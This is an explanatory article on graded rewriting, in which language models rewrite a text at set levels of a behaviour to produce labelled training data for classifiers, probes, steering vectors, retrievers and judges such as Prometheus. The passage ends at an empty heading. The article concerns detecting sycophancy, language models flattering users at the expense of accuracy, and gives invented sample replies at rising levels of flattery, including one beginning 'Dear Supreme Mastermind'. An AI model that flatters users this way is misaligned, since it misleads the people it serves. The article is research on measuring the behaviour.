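# Rewriting documents at graded levels of a behaviour to make training data, and the artefacts this introduces

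## What is graded rewriting, and why is it done?

Graded rewriting is a way of making labelled training data for machine learning. Researchers have a language model rewrite a document several times, requesting a different amount of one behaviour each time. They might ask for slight or heavy flattery, mild or severe toxicity, or a close or loose answer to a search query. The requested amount becomes the label. They then train a second, usually much smaller model on the labelled versions to detect the behaviour in other text or to change how much of it a language model produces. The practice has no settled name, and work on it appears in several separate literatures, including those on persuasion, abusive comments and sycophancy (the tendency of language models to please users at the expense of accuracy).

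In this invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a cover letter for a bakery job. Level 0 is the original reply, and the other four levels are rewrites of it.

| Level of flattery | Reply | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The letter is clear. Cut the second paragraph, which repeats your CV. | 12 |
| 1 | The letter is clear and reads well. I would cut the second paragraph, which repeats your CV. | 17 |
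| 2 | This is a good letter, and you clearly know how to write. You could cut the second paragraph, which repeats your CV. | 22 |
| 3 | What a strong letter! You write with real talent, and any bakery would be lucky to have you. If you like, cut the second paragraph, which repeats your CV. | 29 |
| 4 | What a magnificent letter! I have rarely seen such talent, and any bakery that turned you down would regret it for years. You hardly need my advice, but if you like, you might cut the second paragraph, which repeats your CV. | 41 |

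The text at the start is the *source document*, and the model that rewrites it is the *rewriter*. The number in the left-hand column is the *requested level*, which the prompt specifies. It may differ from the *achieved level*, which is the level readers find in the result. For example, a reader could fairly object that level 1 flatters no more than level 0. Researchers often estimate the achieved level with a *judge*, a language model that scores texts. Anything the rewriter changes besides the behaviour is an *off-target change*. The bakery set has at least one possible example, the advice about the second paragraph, which appears in all five versions but weakens from "Cut" to "you might cut".

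Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) published a similarly structured dataset in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. They started with a neutral reply to a user who gives a self-description and then asks a multiple-choice question. They had a model rewrite the reply three times towards sycophancy and three times towards rejection, which, with the original, gave seven levels from −3 to +3. The replies at +3 are openly sycophantic, and one begins "Dear Supreme Mastermind".

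### What people train on the versions

The simplest thing to build from this data is a *classifier*, a model that takes a text and returns a label or a score. Trained on many sets like the one above, it would estimate how flattering a new reply is.

A *reward model* takes a query and a reply and returns a score for the reply's quality. Developers use these scores to train language models towards answers that people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual formulation, in which the probability that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 is σ(s₁ − s₂). Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a one-point lead for reply 1 gives about 0.73. Rewrites are useful here because they supply pairs of replies that differ in a known way.

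As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations (4,096 per token in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bohacek and colleagues studied). An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes this list as input, and is often just a weighted sum of the entries with a threshold.

A *steering vector* is in the same space but changes the model's output instead of classifying it. The standard method subtracts the mean activation over texts that don't show the behaviour from the mean over texts that do: v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋). Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting it should weaken the behaviour.

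The usual score for a classifier or probe is *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If levels 3 and 4 of the bakery set count as positive and levels 0 and 1 as negative, there are four positive-negative pairs, and a classifier that ranks three of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.75.

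### Other ways to get labelled text

An alternative to rewriting is to collect existing text and label it. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes a version of this that uses model output. Two language models answered prompts in which a user pressed a claim or an opinion, and the researchers sorted the answers by whether the model gave in. Collected text can also need editing. The researchers had another model cut each answer down to the part that showed whether the model gave in, and then trimmed the data until conversations in both classes had the same average length.

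A second method is to have a language model write examples of each class from scratch, without a source document. *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (2023) reports a hard test of this method, in which classifiers sorted research papers into 98 categories. Classifiers trained on real text reached a micro-F1 of 58.2 (an accuracy score with a maximum of 100). Those trained on text from plain prompts reached 26.8, and those trained on text from prompts that also varied its attributes reached 37.9. The method can also produce text with graded labels. For *Beyond Contrastive Learning* (2025), language models wrote documents that answered real search queries at several levels of relevance. But these documents aren't versions of a common original, so any two of them can differ in any respect.

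Other work uses positive and negative pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote a plain reply to add flattery, length or jargon and compared it with a version without the addition. Other researchers give up free rewriting for tighter control. In the sycophancy data of *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), both halves of a pair contain a byte-identical assistant reply, such as "Yes, that's right.", and only the truth of the user's claim differs, so the style of the reply cannot reveal the label. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) similarly uses sums and simple facts, and varies separately whether the user's claim is correct and whether the reply contains praise, to rule out differences of wording. The drawback is that hardly anyone flatters in a fixed sentence, and the paper also checks its findings on more natural conversations.

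Graded rewriting is a compromise between realism and control. The text is less constrained than text made from a template, so it looks more like the text a detector will be used on, but the versions still have a good deal in common because they come from the same source document.

### Reasons for rewriting in degrees

Some behaviours are hard to find in quantity. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research showing that many datasets of abusive comments do not adequately cover indirect toxicity, which works by implication. Which behaviours are rare also depends on the setting. Bohacek and colleagues found that their model's supposedly neutral replies already leaned sycophantic, so a collection of ordinary replies from that model would have too few plain or curt ones. Rewriting can supply examples at whichever end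 of the scale lacks them.

A better argument, and I think the main one in the older literature, is that rewriting stops topic from predicting the label. In a collection of real film reviews, genre predicts sentiment, so a classifier can rely on genre instead of the opinion expressed. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had people edit each review to reverse its verdict and leave the rest unchanged. Each film then appeared once with praise and once with criticism, so genre no longer predicted sentiment. One classifier trained on the original reviews got 79.3% of original reviews right but only 55.7% of edited ones. When trained on both kinds, it got 81.7% and 92.0% right, respectively. These were human edits with two labels, but the same reasoning applies to five levels of flattery about one cover letter.

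The case for using degrees of a behaviour rather than yes or no is newer and less secure. Bohacek and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to break the model's activations into 65,536 features, most of them inactive at any one time and many with a readable meaning. They kept only the features whose average never fell from one level to the next, going outwards from neutral. This excludes a feature that is high at +3 but dips on the way there, which a comparison of the two ends alone would keep. On four test sets, one type of probe (a support vector machine) scored between 98.3% and 100% with the selected features and between 88.3% and 93.3% without the selection. With logistic regression, an equally standard method, the selection helped on two sets and slightly hurt on the other two. The same rewriting procedure produced the test replies, so none of this is a *transfer test*,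 meaning a test on text from another source.

*Beyond Contrastive Learning* argues for using graded synthetic documents to train retrievers (models that find documents for a query). Ordinary training treats every document not marked relevant as equally wrong, which ignores the difference between a nearly relevant document and an unrelated one. Retrievers trained on the graded documents beat conventionally trained ones by a large margin. However, the training objective changed along with the labels, so the improvement can't be attributed to the grades alone.

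### Where the method came from

Kaushik and colleagues made what is called counterfactually augmented data by asking crowd workers to revise documents so that a different label applied and the text stayed coherent, with no unnecessary changes. Workers spent about five minutes on each film review and earned 65 cents for it, and the whole study, which also covered pairs of sentences, cost $10,778.14. Using machines to generate the revisions was an obvious way to cut this cost, and it also led to looser edits. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argued in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal changes produce simplistic examples, and they generated freer rewrites that still resembled the original. Adding these to the training data improved sentiment classifiers, in some settings by more than human edits did.

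Graded rewriting also grew out of text style transfer, the task of changing how a text sounds while keeping what it means. In 2021, Reif and colleagues showed that a large language model could do this from a few examples and an instruction such as "make this more descriptive". Fryer and colleagues kept the examples but used instructions like "make this not about Muslims" to produce counterfactual versions of real internet comments.

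Work on persuasion introduced degrees to this kind of rewriting. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) prompted three language models to make news excerpts, debate turns and chat messages more or less persuasive, without specifying by how much. Three people then judged each of the 2,697 pairs, choosing the more persuasive text and rating the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. The average judgement, on a scale from −3 to 3, became the target for a regression model. Bohacek and colleagues took the level from the number of rewriting steps rather than from human judgements.

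Meanwhile, rewriting had become routine on a far larger scale for *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Maini and colleagues (2024) rephrased web pages in several styles. Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues (2024) repeated and extended this work in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*, using styles from toddler-friendly to erudite. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe their method, REWIRE, in which a model works out the purpose of a mediocre web page and then writes a better version. These rewrites are meant to provide more usable text and carry no behaviour labels, and nobody trains a detector on the difference between the versions. Two of the studies also give reason for caution about replacing real text with rewrites. Models trained only on English rewrites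 had lower average benchmark scores than models trained on web text, and the gains came mostly from mixing the two.

### Artefacts

An *artefact* is a feature that predicts the label in the corpus but is not part of the behaviour. The right-hand column of the bakery set contains one, reply length, which increases at every level, from 12 words to 41. A program that only counted words would therefore put all five replies in the right order and separate the top two levels from the bottom two with an AUROC of 1. On real conversations, it would classify every long explanation as flattery.

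Length also varies with the level of the behaviour in real corpora. Pauli and colleagues told their rewriters to keep the length similar, because they suspected it might be a shallow cue for persuasion, but the less persuasive versions still tended to be shorter and the more persuasive ones a bit longer. In Bohacek and colleagues' data, replies averaged about 454 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the neutral level, 370 at +3 and 351 at −3. Length falls at every step away from neutral in both directions, and they selected features on each side separately, so a feature that merely tracks shortness could still be chosen. They were reassured that length does not rise steadily across all seven levels, but that does not rule out such a feature.

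Whether a change counts as an artefact depends on how the behaviour is defined. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) had human replies rewritten to sound more receptive to the other person's view, and almost every rewrite also became more validating or more positive. Some of this follows from the instructions, which asked the rewriter to show that it had listened. Before training starts, researchers have to decide, as part of defining receptiveness, whether a detector of it should respond to warmth.

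Other artefacts are unrelated to the behaviour, however it is defined. A *rewrite trace* is a regular mark of style, wording or format that a rewriter leaves in its text, whatever the level. If it appears equally at all levels, it is harmless because it doesn't distinguish one level from another. But if a person wrote the level-0 reply about the bakery and a language model wrote the other four, any regular feature of the model's writing, even its punctuation, would distinguish the reply with no flattery from those with some.

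## How is a graded rewrite corpus made?

Writing the bakery set takes a few minutes, but a corpus for training a classifier might contain 2,000 such sets. One careless phrase in the prompt would then affect all 10,000 texts. To build the corpus, researchers have to choose source documents, define the levels, write a prompt, generate the versions, label them, filter out the failures and split the rest into training and test data.

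Two projects document these decisions unusually well. *Beyond Contrastive Learning* introduces SyCL, a method that trains a retriever on passages at four levels of relevance to a search query. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained a judge of the same name on responses at every score from 1 to 5, and several later judges use the same method. Both projects have a language model write new text for a query or an instruction instead of rewriting a source document, so the versions share a question but not their wording. Rewriting still involves the same decisions, and nearly all of them affect which artefacts the corpus will contain.

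### Sources and levels

Rewrites keep the topics and format of their sources, so the sources should resemble the text on which the detector will eventually run. A source that already shows the behaviour makes a poor level 0. Bohacek and colleagues' neutral replies, for example, leaned sycophantic. If the total number of texts is fixed, adding levels means using fewer sources. A corpus of 10,000 texts can have 2,000 sources at five levels or 5,000 sources at two, and the second covers many more topics.

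The researcher then decides whether to use the untouched source as level 0. Using the source saves a fifth of the generation in a five-level corpus and keeps some authentic text in it, but makes the human-written level 0 the only level without the rewriter's traces. If the model rewrites level 0 too, every level has those traces, but the corpus no longer contains any real text. A request to rewrite a reply without adding any flattery is also odd, and the model may copy the reply almost word for word, which would again leave level 0 with few of the rewriter's traces.

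Words like "slightly" and "very" leave the size of each step to the rewriter, so it is safer to describe what a reader should find at each level. For flattery, a reply might praise the letter at level 2, praise the writer as well at level 3, and at level 4 contain so much praise that it crowds out the advice. In the bakery set, the weakening from "Cut" to "you might cut" is part of the behaviour under that level 4 definition, but an off-target change under a definition that mentions only praise.

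SyCL takes its definitions of four relevance levels from the guidelines of TREC Deep Learning, a series of search evaluations. A perfectly relevant passage (labelled 3) contains the exact answer to the query. A highly relevant one (2) contains some answer, but it may be unclear or buried in other material. A related passage (1) seems to be on the subject but doesn't answer the query, and an irrelevant one (0) has nothing to do with it. The numbering makes the steps look equal, but only passages labelled 3 or 2 contain any answer. The researchers suspect that with many more levels, the differences would be too subtle for current models to follow.

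### One call or several

SyCL prompts the model for all four passages in one call, starting with the most relevant. The researchers reason that ranking depends on relative relevance, and a model writing a "highly relevant" passage can't compare it with a "perfectly relevant" one from another call. With the earlier passages in its context, the model can make each new one a little less relevant than the last.

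Kim and colleagues used a separate call for each score. In early experiments they generated every component in one call, and the responses for different scores were too similar. This doesn't really contradict SyCL's results, because the single call in those experiments had to produce far more than SyCL's four passages. The separate calls weren't fully independent either, since each included a reference answer worth a 5.

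Real examples can also define the levels when each level is generated in a separate call. *A Novel Data Augmentation Approach for Automatic Speaking Assessment on Opinion Expressions* (2025) describes a way to simulate language learners of different proficiency. The prompt for each level contains the task and several transcribed answers from real test-takers at that level, and the model answers in the same style. This ties the levels to real performance, but the new text can also reproduce anything else the examples at one level share, such as a favourite topic.

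Each of these arrangements can produce its own artefact. In SyCL's single call, the most relevant passage always comes first and the irrelevant one last, so if the model's writing gets shorter or more repetitive as the output goes on, length and repetition will vary with the level. Separate calls avoid this, but neighbouring levels may overlap. In Bohacek and colleagues' stepwise rewriting, a reply at +3 has been through the model three times and a reply at +1 only once, so any trace that builds up with each pass will also increase with the level.

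### Requested or judged labels

Using the requested level as the label takes the least work, and both SyCL and Prometheus do this. It also gives equal numbers of texts at every level, so a model can't do well by favouring the most common label. However, a text may not match the level requested. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 score responses it had written to match particular scores, and the requested and assigned scores had a correlation of about 0.74 (1 would be perfect agreement). Inconsistent scoring probably doesn't fully explain this, because when GPT-4 scored other models' responses repeatedly, its scores correlated with one another at between 0.84 and 0.95.

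A good judge's score should be closer to the achieved level than the requested level is, but using it as the label also brings in the judge's preferences. If the judge tends to score longer replies higher for flattery, longer texts will move up a level, and the corpus will acquire a length artefact even if the rewriter kept all versions of each document the same length. The number of texts at each level will also become unequal. A compromise is to keep the requested level as the label and use the judge only to discard texts that clearly missed it.

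### Rejected texts and incomplete sets

Rejecting even a small share of the texts can leave many sources with incomplete sets. Suppose a judge rejects 15% of the 10,000 texts, independently of one another. That leaves 8,500, but a source keeps its full set only if all five versions pass, which has a probability of 0.85⁵, or about 0.444. Of the 2,000 sources, about 887 keep all five versions, 783 lose one, and 330 lose two or more. A researcher who uses only complete sets has about 4,440 texts, less than half of the original corpus.

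Rejections are unlikely to be independent in practice. Suppose a corpus has 2,000 sources with five versions of each, and 1,500 texts are rejected. If the rejections remove every version of 300 difficult sources, 1,700 complete sets remain. If each rejected text belongs to a different source, only 500 remain. The second case could arise if a rewriter fails at a single level, for instance by refusing three-quarters of all requests for severe toxicity.

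Keeping the incomplete sets retains more text but can undo the main benefit of rewriting, which is that topic doesn't predict the label. If the rewriter can write heavy flattery about cover letters but usually fails to do so about medical test results, medical replies will be scarce at level 4, and a classifier can learn to associate medical vocabulary with less flattery.

Retrying each failed text once recovers most of the loss. If 15% of the retries also fail, the overall failure rate falls to 2.25% and about 1,785 sets are complete. However, retries also select for whatever features the judge tends to pass, most strongly at the levels where the rewriter fails most often.

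### Splitting by source

Before training, the researcher sets aside part of the corpus for testing. All versions of a source have to go on the same side of the split. If each of the 10,000 texts were assigned to the test set at random with a probability of 20%, a given test text would have a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of having at least one sibling in the training set. The classifier would already have been trained on the same cover letter and the same bakery, so its score would partly reflect memorisation.

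The usual way to prevent this kind of leakage is to remove near-duplicates. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), which trained classifiers to identify the model that wrote a text, removed about 0.1% of its data for this reason. This doesn't work for a graded rewrite corpus, because the versions of each source are near-duplicates by design. Instead, the researcher has to remove near-duplicates among the sources, then assign each source and all its versions to either training or testing, for example 1,600 sources to training and 400 to testing.

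### SyCL

The SyCL prompt instructs the model to act as a data engineer writing passages to teach a ranking system. After the four definitions, it instructs the model to avoid copying the query, not to explain why a passage is or isn't relevant, and to vary how passages are made less relevant, for instance by making one less accurate and another less complete. As a check, the model should imagine how Google Search would rank the four passages. The prompt then shows one example query with four real passages, which the researchers drew at random from about 80 annotated queries, followed by the query that needs passages.

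Several instructions are intended to prevent artefacts. Half of the prompts set a length of 2, 5, 10 or 15 sentences, and 60% set a reading level of high school, college or PhD. Each setting applies to all four passages, so it adds variety without making the levels easier to tell apart. The researchers had also noticed that the most relevant passage tended to give the full answer in its first sentence, which made it easy to spot, so in 30% of the prompts they told the model not to do this. The real examples were meant to bring the style closer to that of real passages, because without them the synthetic passages were noticeably clearer and more direct.

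In one set of results for the query "what do cells do?", the level 3 passage lists the functions of cells, level 2 describes some specialised cells, level 1 is about tissues and organs, and level 0 is about Paris and the Eiffel Tower. A rewriter that had to keep most of a source document could hardly change the subject this much.

Llama 3.3 70B wrote the passages for training queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of real searches, which gave a corpus of about two million. The researchers then used it to train Contriever, a retriever that turns queries and passages into lists of numbers called embeddings. The score s of a passage is the inner product of its embedding with that of the query. The conventional loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is InfoNCE:

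−log( exp(s⁺) / Σ exp(s) )

Here s⁺ is the score of the one relevant passage, and the sum is over all passages in the list. Swapping the scores of a related passage and an irrelevant one does not change this loss.

SyCL replaces it with a loss based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. For each batch of queries, the labels go into a matrix H and the retriever's scores into a matrix Ĥ, with a row for each query and a column for each passage. The calculation treats the rows of each matrix as samples from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance C. The standard formula for the squared distance between two Gaussians is

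D = ‖μ_H − μ_Ĥ‖² + tr( C_H + C_Ĥ − 2(C_H C_Ĥ)^½ )

The first term grows when the average scores move away from the average labels, and the second grows when the scores vary across the batch differently from the labels. The paper prints a minus sign before the trace, tr, but this looks like a misprint, since the loss would then fall as the covariances moved apart. The researchers acknowledge that neither the labels nor the scores are Gaussian, but defend the approximation on its results.

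The table gives those results in nDCG@10, a measure of how well the top ten passages are ranked, with a maximum of 100. DL19 is a test set of MS MARCO searches, and the BEIR figure is an average over 14 search datasets not used in training. All the test passages are real, so these are transfer tests.

| Training data | Labels | Loss | DL19 | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Contriever as supplied) | – | – | 45.5 | 37.1 |
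| Synthetic | Two levels | InfoNCE | 55.3 | 36.8 |
| Synthetic | Two levels | Wasserstein | 48.9 | 40.5 |
| Synthetic | Four levels | Wasserstein | 59.6 | 43.2 |
| Real | Two levels | InfoNCE | 63.0 | 40.9 |
| Real and synthetic | Four levels | Wasserstein | 63.2 | 44.2 |

The third row separates the effect of the grades from that of the new loss. With the Wasserstein loss held fixed, going from two levels to four adds 2.7 points on BEIR and 10.7 on DL19, which is decent evidence that the grades help. The benefit may depend on the loss, since RankNet, an older ranking loss, reached only 35.3 on BEIR with all four levels.

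The precautions in the prompt had only a small effect on the BEIR score. It fell from 43.2 to 42.8 without the randomly chosen instructions, and by the same amount without the real examples. The artefacts may have been weak, or the precautions may have removed only some of them, but an average ranking score is too coarse to distinguish these explanations.

### Prometheus and its successors

To make their training data, the Feedback Collection, Kim and colleagues wrote 50 scoring rubrics by hand, each with a criterion and a description of every score from 1 to 5. They had GPT-4 expand the set to 1,000 rubrics, then write 20 instructions for each rubric and five responses to each instruction. This produced 100,000 responses, 20,000 at each score. Each response came with written feedback justifying its score.

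The researchers were worried about length because language models acting as judges tend to prefer longer responses. Their prompt for each response therefore said that quality should depend on the rubric and not on length. It also required the same length as the reference answer and gave that answer's number of sentences as the target. Most responses came out at close to 200 tokens whatever their score, and the researchers describe the sentence count as crucial to this. Pauli and colleagues, who asked only for similar length, still got longer texts at the persuasive end. The models and tasks were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but an explicit number is easy to add to a prompt. It may have a side effect, since a response that would deserve a 1 for leaving things out now has to fill the same space with something else.

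The prompt also instructed GPT-4 not to use the rubric's keywords in the response. Without this rule, GPT-4 might write a response meant to score high for empathy by simply calling it empathetic, and a judge could learn to look for that word.

The resulting judge, Prometheus, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-Chat 13B. On new responses made by the same procedure, its scores correlated with the requested scores at 0.861 for rubrics it had seen in training and 0.860 for new ones, compared with about 0.74 for GPT-4. Kim and colleagues consider this advantage natural for a model trained on such data, but its source is unclear. Prometheus may judge quality better, or it may have learned how GPT-4 writes when asked for a response that merits a score of 2.

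Prometheus had much more difficulty scoring responses from other models. On three existing benchmarks, its scores had a correlation of about 0.47 with GPT-4's. The drop can't be attributed to the text alone, because the target also changed from the score requested when a response was written to the score GPT-4 assigned after reading it. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks' shorter, simpler instructions were partly responsible. Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4's, but this test covered only 45 responses, some of which came from the same procedure as the training data.

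*Prometheus-Vision* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied the recipe to questions about images. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote 150,000 responses, 30,000 at each score, under the same rule about length. The responses averaged 417 words, and their lengths were spread evenly across the scores, so length didn't give away the score. The larger of the two judges trained on them reached a correlation of 0.83 with GPT-4V on new examples of the same kind, but only 0.39 to 0.65 on three sets of questions with mostly short answers. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the long responses in the training data.

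*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) later turned the scores into comparisons. It paired the five responses to each instruction in all ten possible ways and labelled the response with the higher requested score as the winner, which produced 200,000 training examples from the original 100,000 responses. This method relies on the responses being in the right order even at neighbouring levels, such as 3 and 4.

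*M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to five more languages, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the writer. It used only five of the ten pairs: the response at 5 against each of the others, and the response at 4 against the one at 2. This leaves out most of the pairs with close scores, but the response at 5 appears in four of the five pairs and always wins, so a judge could do well by recognising how Claude writes a 5, without comparing the two responses.

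The same project also produced the nearest thing to graded rewriting in this line of work. For each of eight language pairs, Pombal and colleagues had Claude write 2,000 source texts and translate each one five times, once at each quality level from 1 to 5, for a total of 80,000 translations. As in a rewrite corpus, the five versions share a source and are all supposed to carry its meaning. When a 7-billion-parameter judge was tested on other systems' translations of book excerpts, adding this data to its training raised its rank correlation with the human ranking from 0.28 to 0.42. But when the judge had to choose the best of 30 answers to a general question, its choices beat the model's default answer 59.7% of the time, compared with 61.4% without the translation data.

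## Do the rewrites reach the level they were asked for?

In SyCL and Prometheus, a text that misses its requested level gets a wrong label. The amount of harm depends on how the rewriter misses the level and on what researchers train with the labels.

Suppose readers rate the flattery in the five bakery replies from 0 to 10, and the average ratings are 0, 1, 4, 5 and 9. The replies are in the right order, but the steps between them are 1, 3, 1 and 4 points. Training on pairs, as in Prometheus 2, needs only the order, and so does Bohacek and colleagues' method of selecting features. A regression model also needs labels that reflect the size of each step. With labels from 0 to 4, it learns to treat the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although these readers' ratings make the second four times as large.

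Rewrites can be evenly spaced and still miss the levels they were asked for. If the ratings for levels 0 to 4 were 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, the levels would be in order and evenly spaced, but the level 0 rewrites would already contain some flattery and the level 4 rewrites only a moderate amount. A detector trained on this set would get no examples of heavy flattery.

### Miscalibration and side effects

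A rewriter can also reach the right level of flattery but change something else in the text. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured both kinds of failure. They treat a text as a point whose coordinates are measured attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1. The source text is at point s, the request sets a goal g, and the rewrite is at r. The steering error is the straight-line distance from r to g.

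They then split the error, e = g − r, into a part that lies along the requested movement (e∥) and a part at right angles to it (e⊥):

miscalibration = ‖e∥‖ / ‖g − s‖

orthogonality = ‖e⊥‖ / ‖r − s‖

Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot divided by the requested movement. Orthogonality measures side effects as the share of the actual movement that was perpendicular to the requested movement. It equals the sine of the angle between the two movements, so it can't exceed 1.

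For example, suppose the source scores 0.2 on flattery and 0.3 on length, and the request is to raise flattery to 0.6 without changing length. The goal is then (0.6, 0.3), but the rewrite scores (0.5, 0.7). It falls short on flattery by 0.1 of the requested 0.4, so its miscalibration is 0.25. It moved 0.3 in flattery and 0.4 in length, a distance of 0.5, so its orthogonality is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A judge that looked only at flattery would call this a decent attempt, but the steering error is about 0.41, slightly worse than the 0.40 for returning the source unchanged.

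Chang and colleagues used four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A program can calculate all four, so they didn't have to rely on a judge. They took 64 source texts from news, Reddit posts, novels and film synopses, and set 32 goals for each text. Each goal was to change three attributes and leave the fourth alone. The prompts said "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. The scoring grouped results into matching bands so that models weren't marked down because these words are vague.

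Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for levels picked at random. Larger models came closer to moving texts the requested distance, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects hardly improved with size, and even the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median orthogonality of 0.718. That corresponds to an angle of about 46°, which means a text moves slightly further away from the requested direction than along it.

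This probably overstates the problem for graded rewriting, which usually involves only one requested change. When a goal has three requested changes, making them in the wrong proportions also counts as a side effect, even if the fourth attribute doesn't change.

The direction of the side effects is more worrying. When a prompt asked Llama 3.3 70B for harder text and didn't mention formality, the text tended to become more formal too. The median error was 0.404 for requests that followed this tendency (harder and more formal, or easier and less formal) and 0.535 for requests that went against it. If asking for more flattery makes text longer in the same way, length becomes an artefact in the training data.

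### Attempts to improve the rewriter

Chang and colleagues tried several prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, including some that gave specific instructions for each change and some that asked the model to explain its edits. Some prompts lowered orthogonality, the measure of side effects, but it stayed high under all of them. Adding specific instructions and removing the instruction to change nothing else cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, so the removed instruction may have made the model change too little.

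Best-of-N sampling, which generates N rewrites and keeps the one with the lowest steering error, worked better. With four attempts, the 8B model reached a median error of 0.404, lower than the best single-attempt result (0.429, from GPT-4.1). The 8B model can therefore produce better rewrites than it usually does. Beyond four attempts, each doubling of N, up to 128, lowered the median error by only 0.031 or less. The method also needs a reliable measure of every attribute, which is easy to get for length but hard for flattery.

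The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. They requested changes only in reading difficulty or formality, one at a time, which makes this test closer to graded rewriting than the main experiment. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests on new source texts.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
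|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

The untrained model's rewrites appear to have few side effects, but their miscalibration was about the same as if the source had been left unchanged. In 13.2% of cases the model copied the source. Training on the full steering error ended the copying and brought the rewrites much closer to their goals, with about as many side effects as before. It also made the edits much heavier. BLEU, a measure of the wording shared with the source, fell from 0.864 to 0.529 out of 1. Heavier edits leave more room for rewrite traces.

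A researcher who builds a corpus by keeping every rewrite that a judge places at the right level of flattery, and checks nothing else, is applying the same criterion as the miscalibration-only reward in the fourth row. Orthogonality more than doubled under that reward, and the same could happen in the corpus.

### Requesting a level by number

Replacing "slightly" and "much" with numbers doesn't remove the problem. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put settings such as "formality: 2/7" before ordinary writing requests to Qwen3-8B. The model wrote new text instead of rewriting a source, and the settings didn't include a description of each level. A judge rated each text from 1 to 7, and the researchers fitted a line to the ratings. A model that followed the scale exactly would have a slope of 1. The average slope was 0.32 with one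 judge and 0.31 with another, so raising the requested level from 1 to 7 raised the rating by less than two points instead of six. With the second judge, the slope was 0.45 when the prompt set one attribute and 0.26 when it set three.

Some of this compression could come from the judges. The first agreed only moderately with human raters (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and a judge that avoids the ends of the scale flattens the slope even if the texts are right. But the same two judges recorded slopes of 0.61 and 0.58 for Zhang and colleagues' own method, so they could register larger differences when the text contained them. That method works on the probabilities of each next token:

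log p = log p₀ + λ(log p₁ − log p₀)

Here p₀ is the probability without the style instruction and p₁ the probability with it. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prompting, higher values exaggerate the instruction's effect, and negative values reverse it. The method worked badly for some of the attributes closest to flattery. The slope fell from 0.34 to 0.10 for "friendly" and from 0.31 to −0.08 for "generous".

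Models seem to get the order of the levels right more reliably than the distances between them. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, had three models of 11 to 14 billion parameters write arguments, stories and descriptions of data at five levels, from 0 for none of a quality to 4 for the maximum. GPT-4.1 compared the five texts in pairs, and the researchers correlated the resulting ranking with the requested order. The average correlation was between 0.73 and 0.95 for humour, depending on the model and task, and between 0.80 and 1.00 for formality. Clarity was the exception, with a correlation of −0.02 for Llama 3.2 11B's arguments, perhaps because the model writes about equally clearly whatever the prompt requests. A high correlation doesn't mean that the steps are large or equal, since five texts that are each only slightly funnier than the last would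 also have a correlation of 1.

Control weakened when the prompt set two qualities at once. Llama's correlation for humour in descriptions of data was 0.73 when humour was the only quality set, 0.31 when the prompt also set a fixed level of persuasiveness, and 0.17 when the level of persuasiveness varied at random. Qwen3 14B's correlation fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84 and 0.81. In graded rewriting, an obvious way to suppress an off-target change is to set a level for that quality too, for example by requesting flattery at 3 and formality at 2. With a weaker rewriter, the extra instruction could weaken control over flattery.

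### When the error varies with the level

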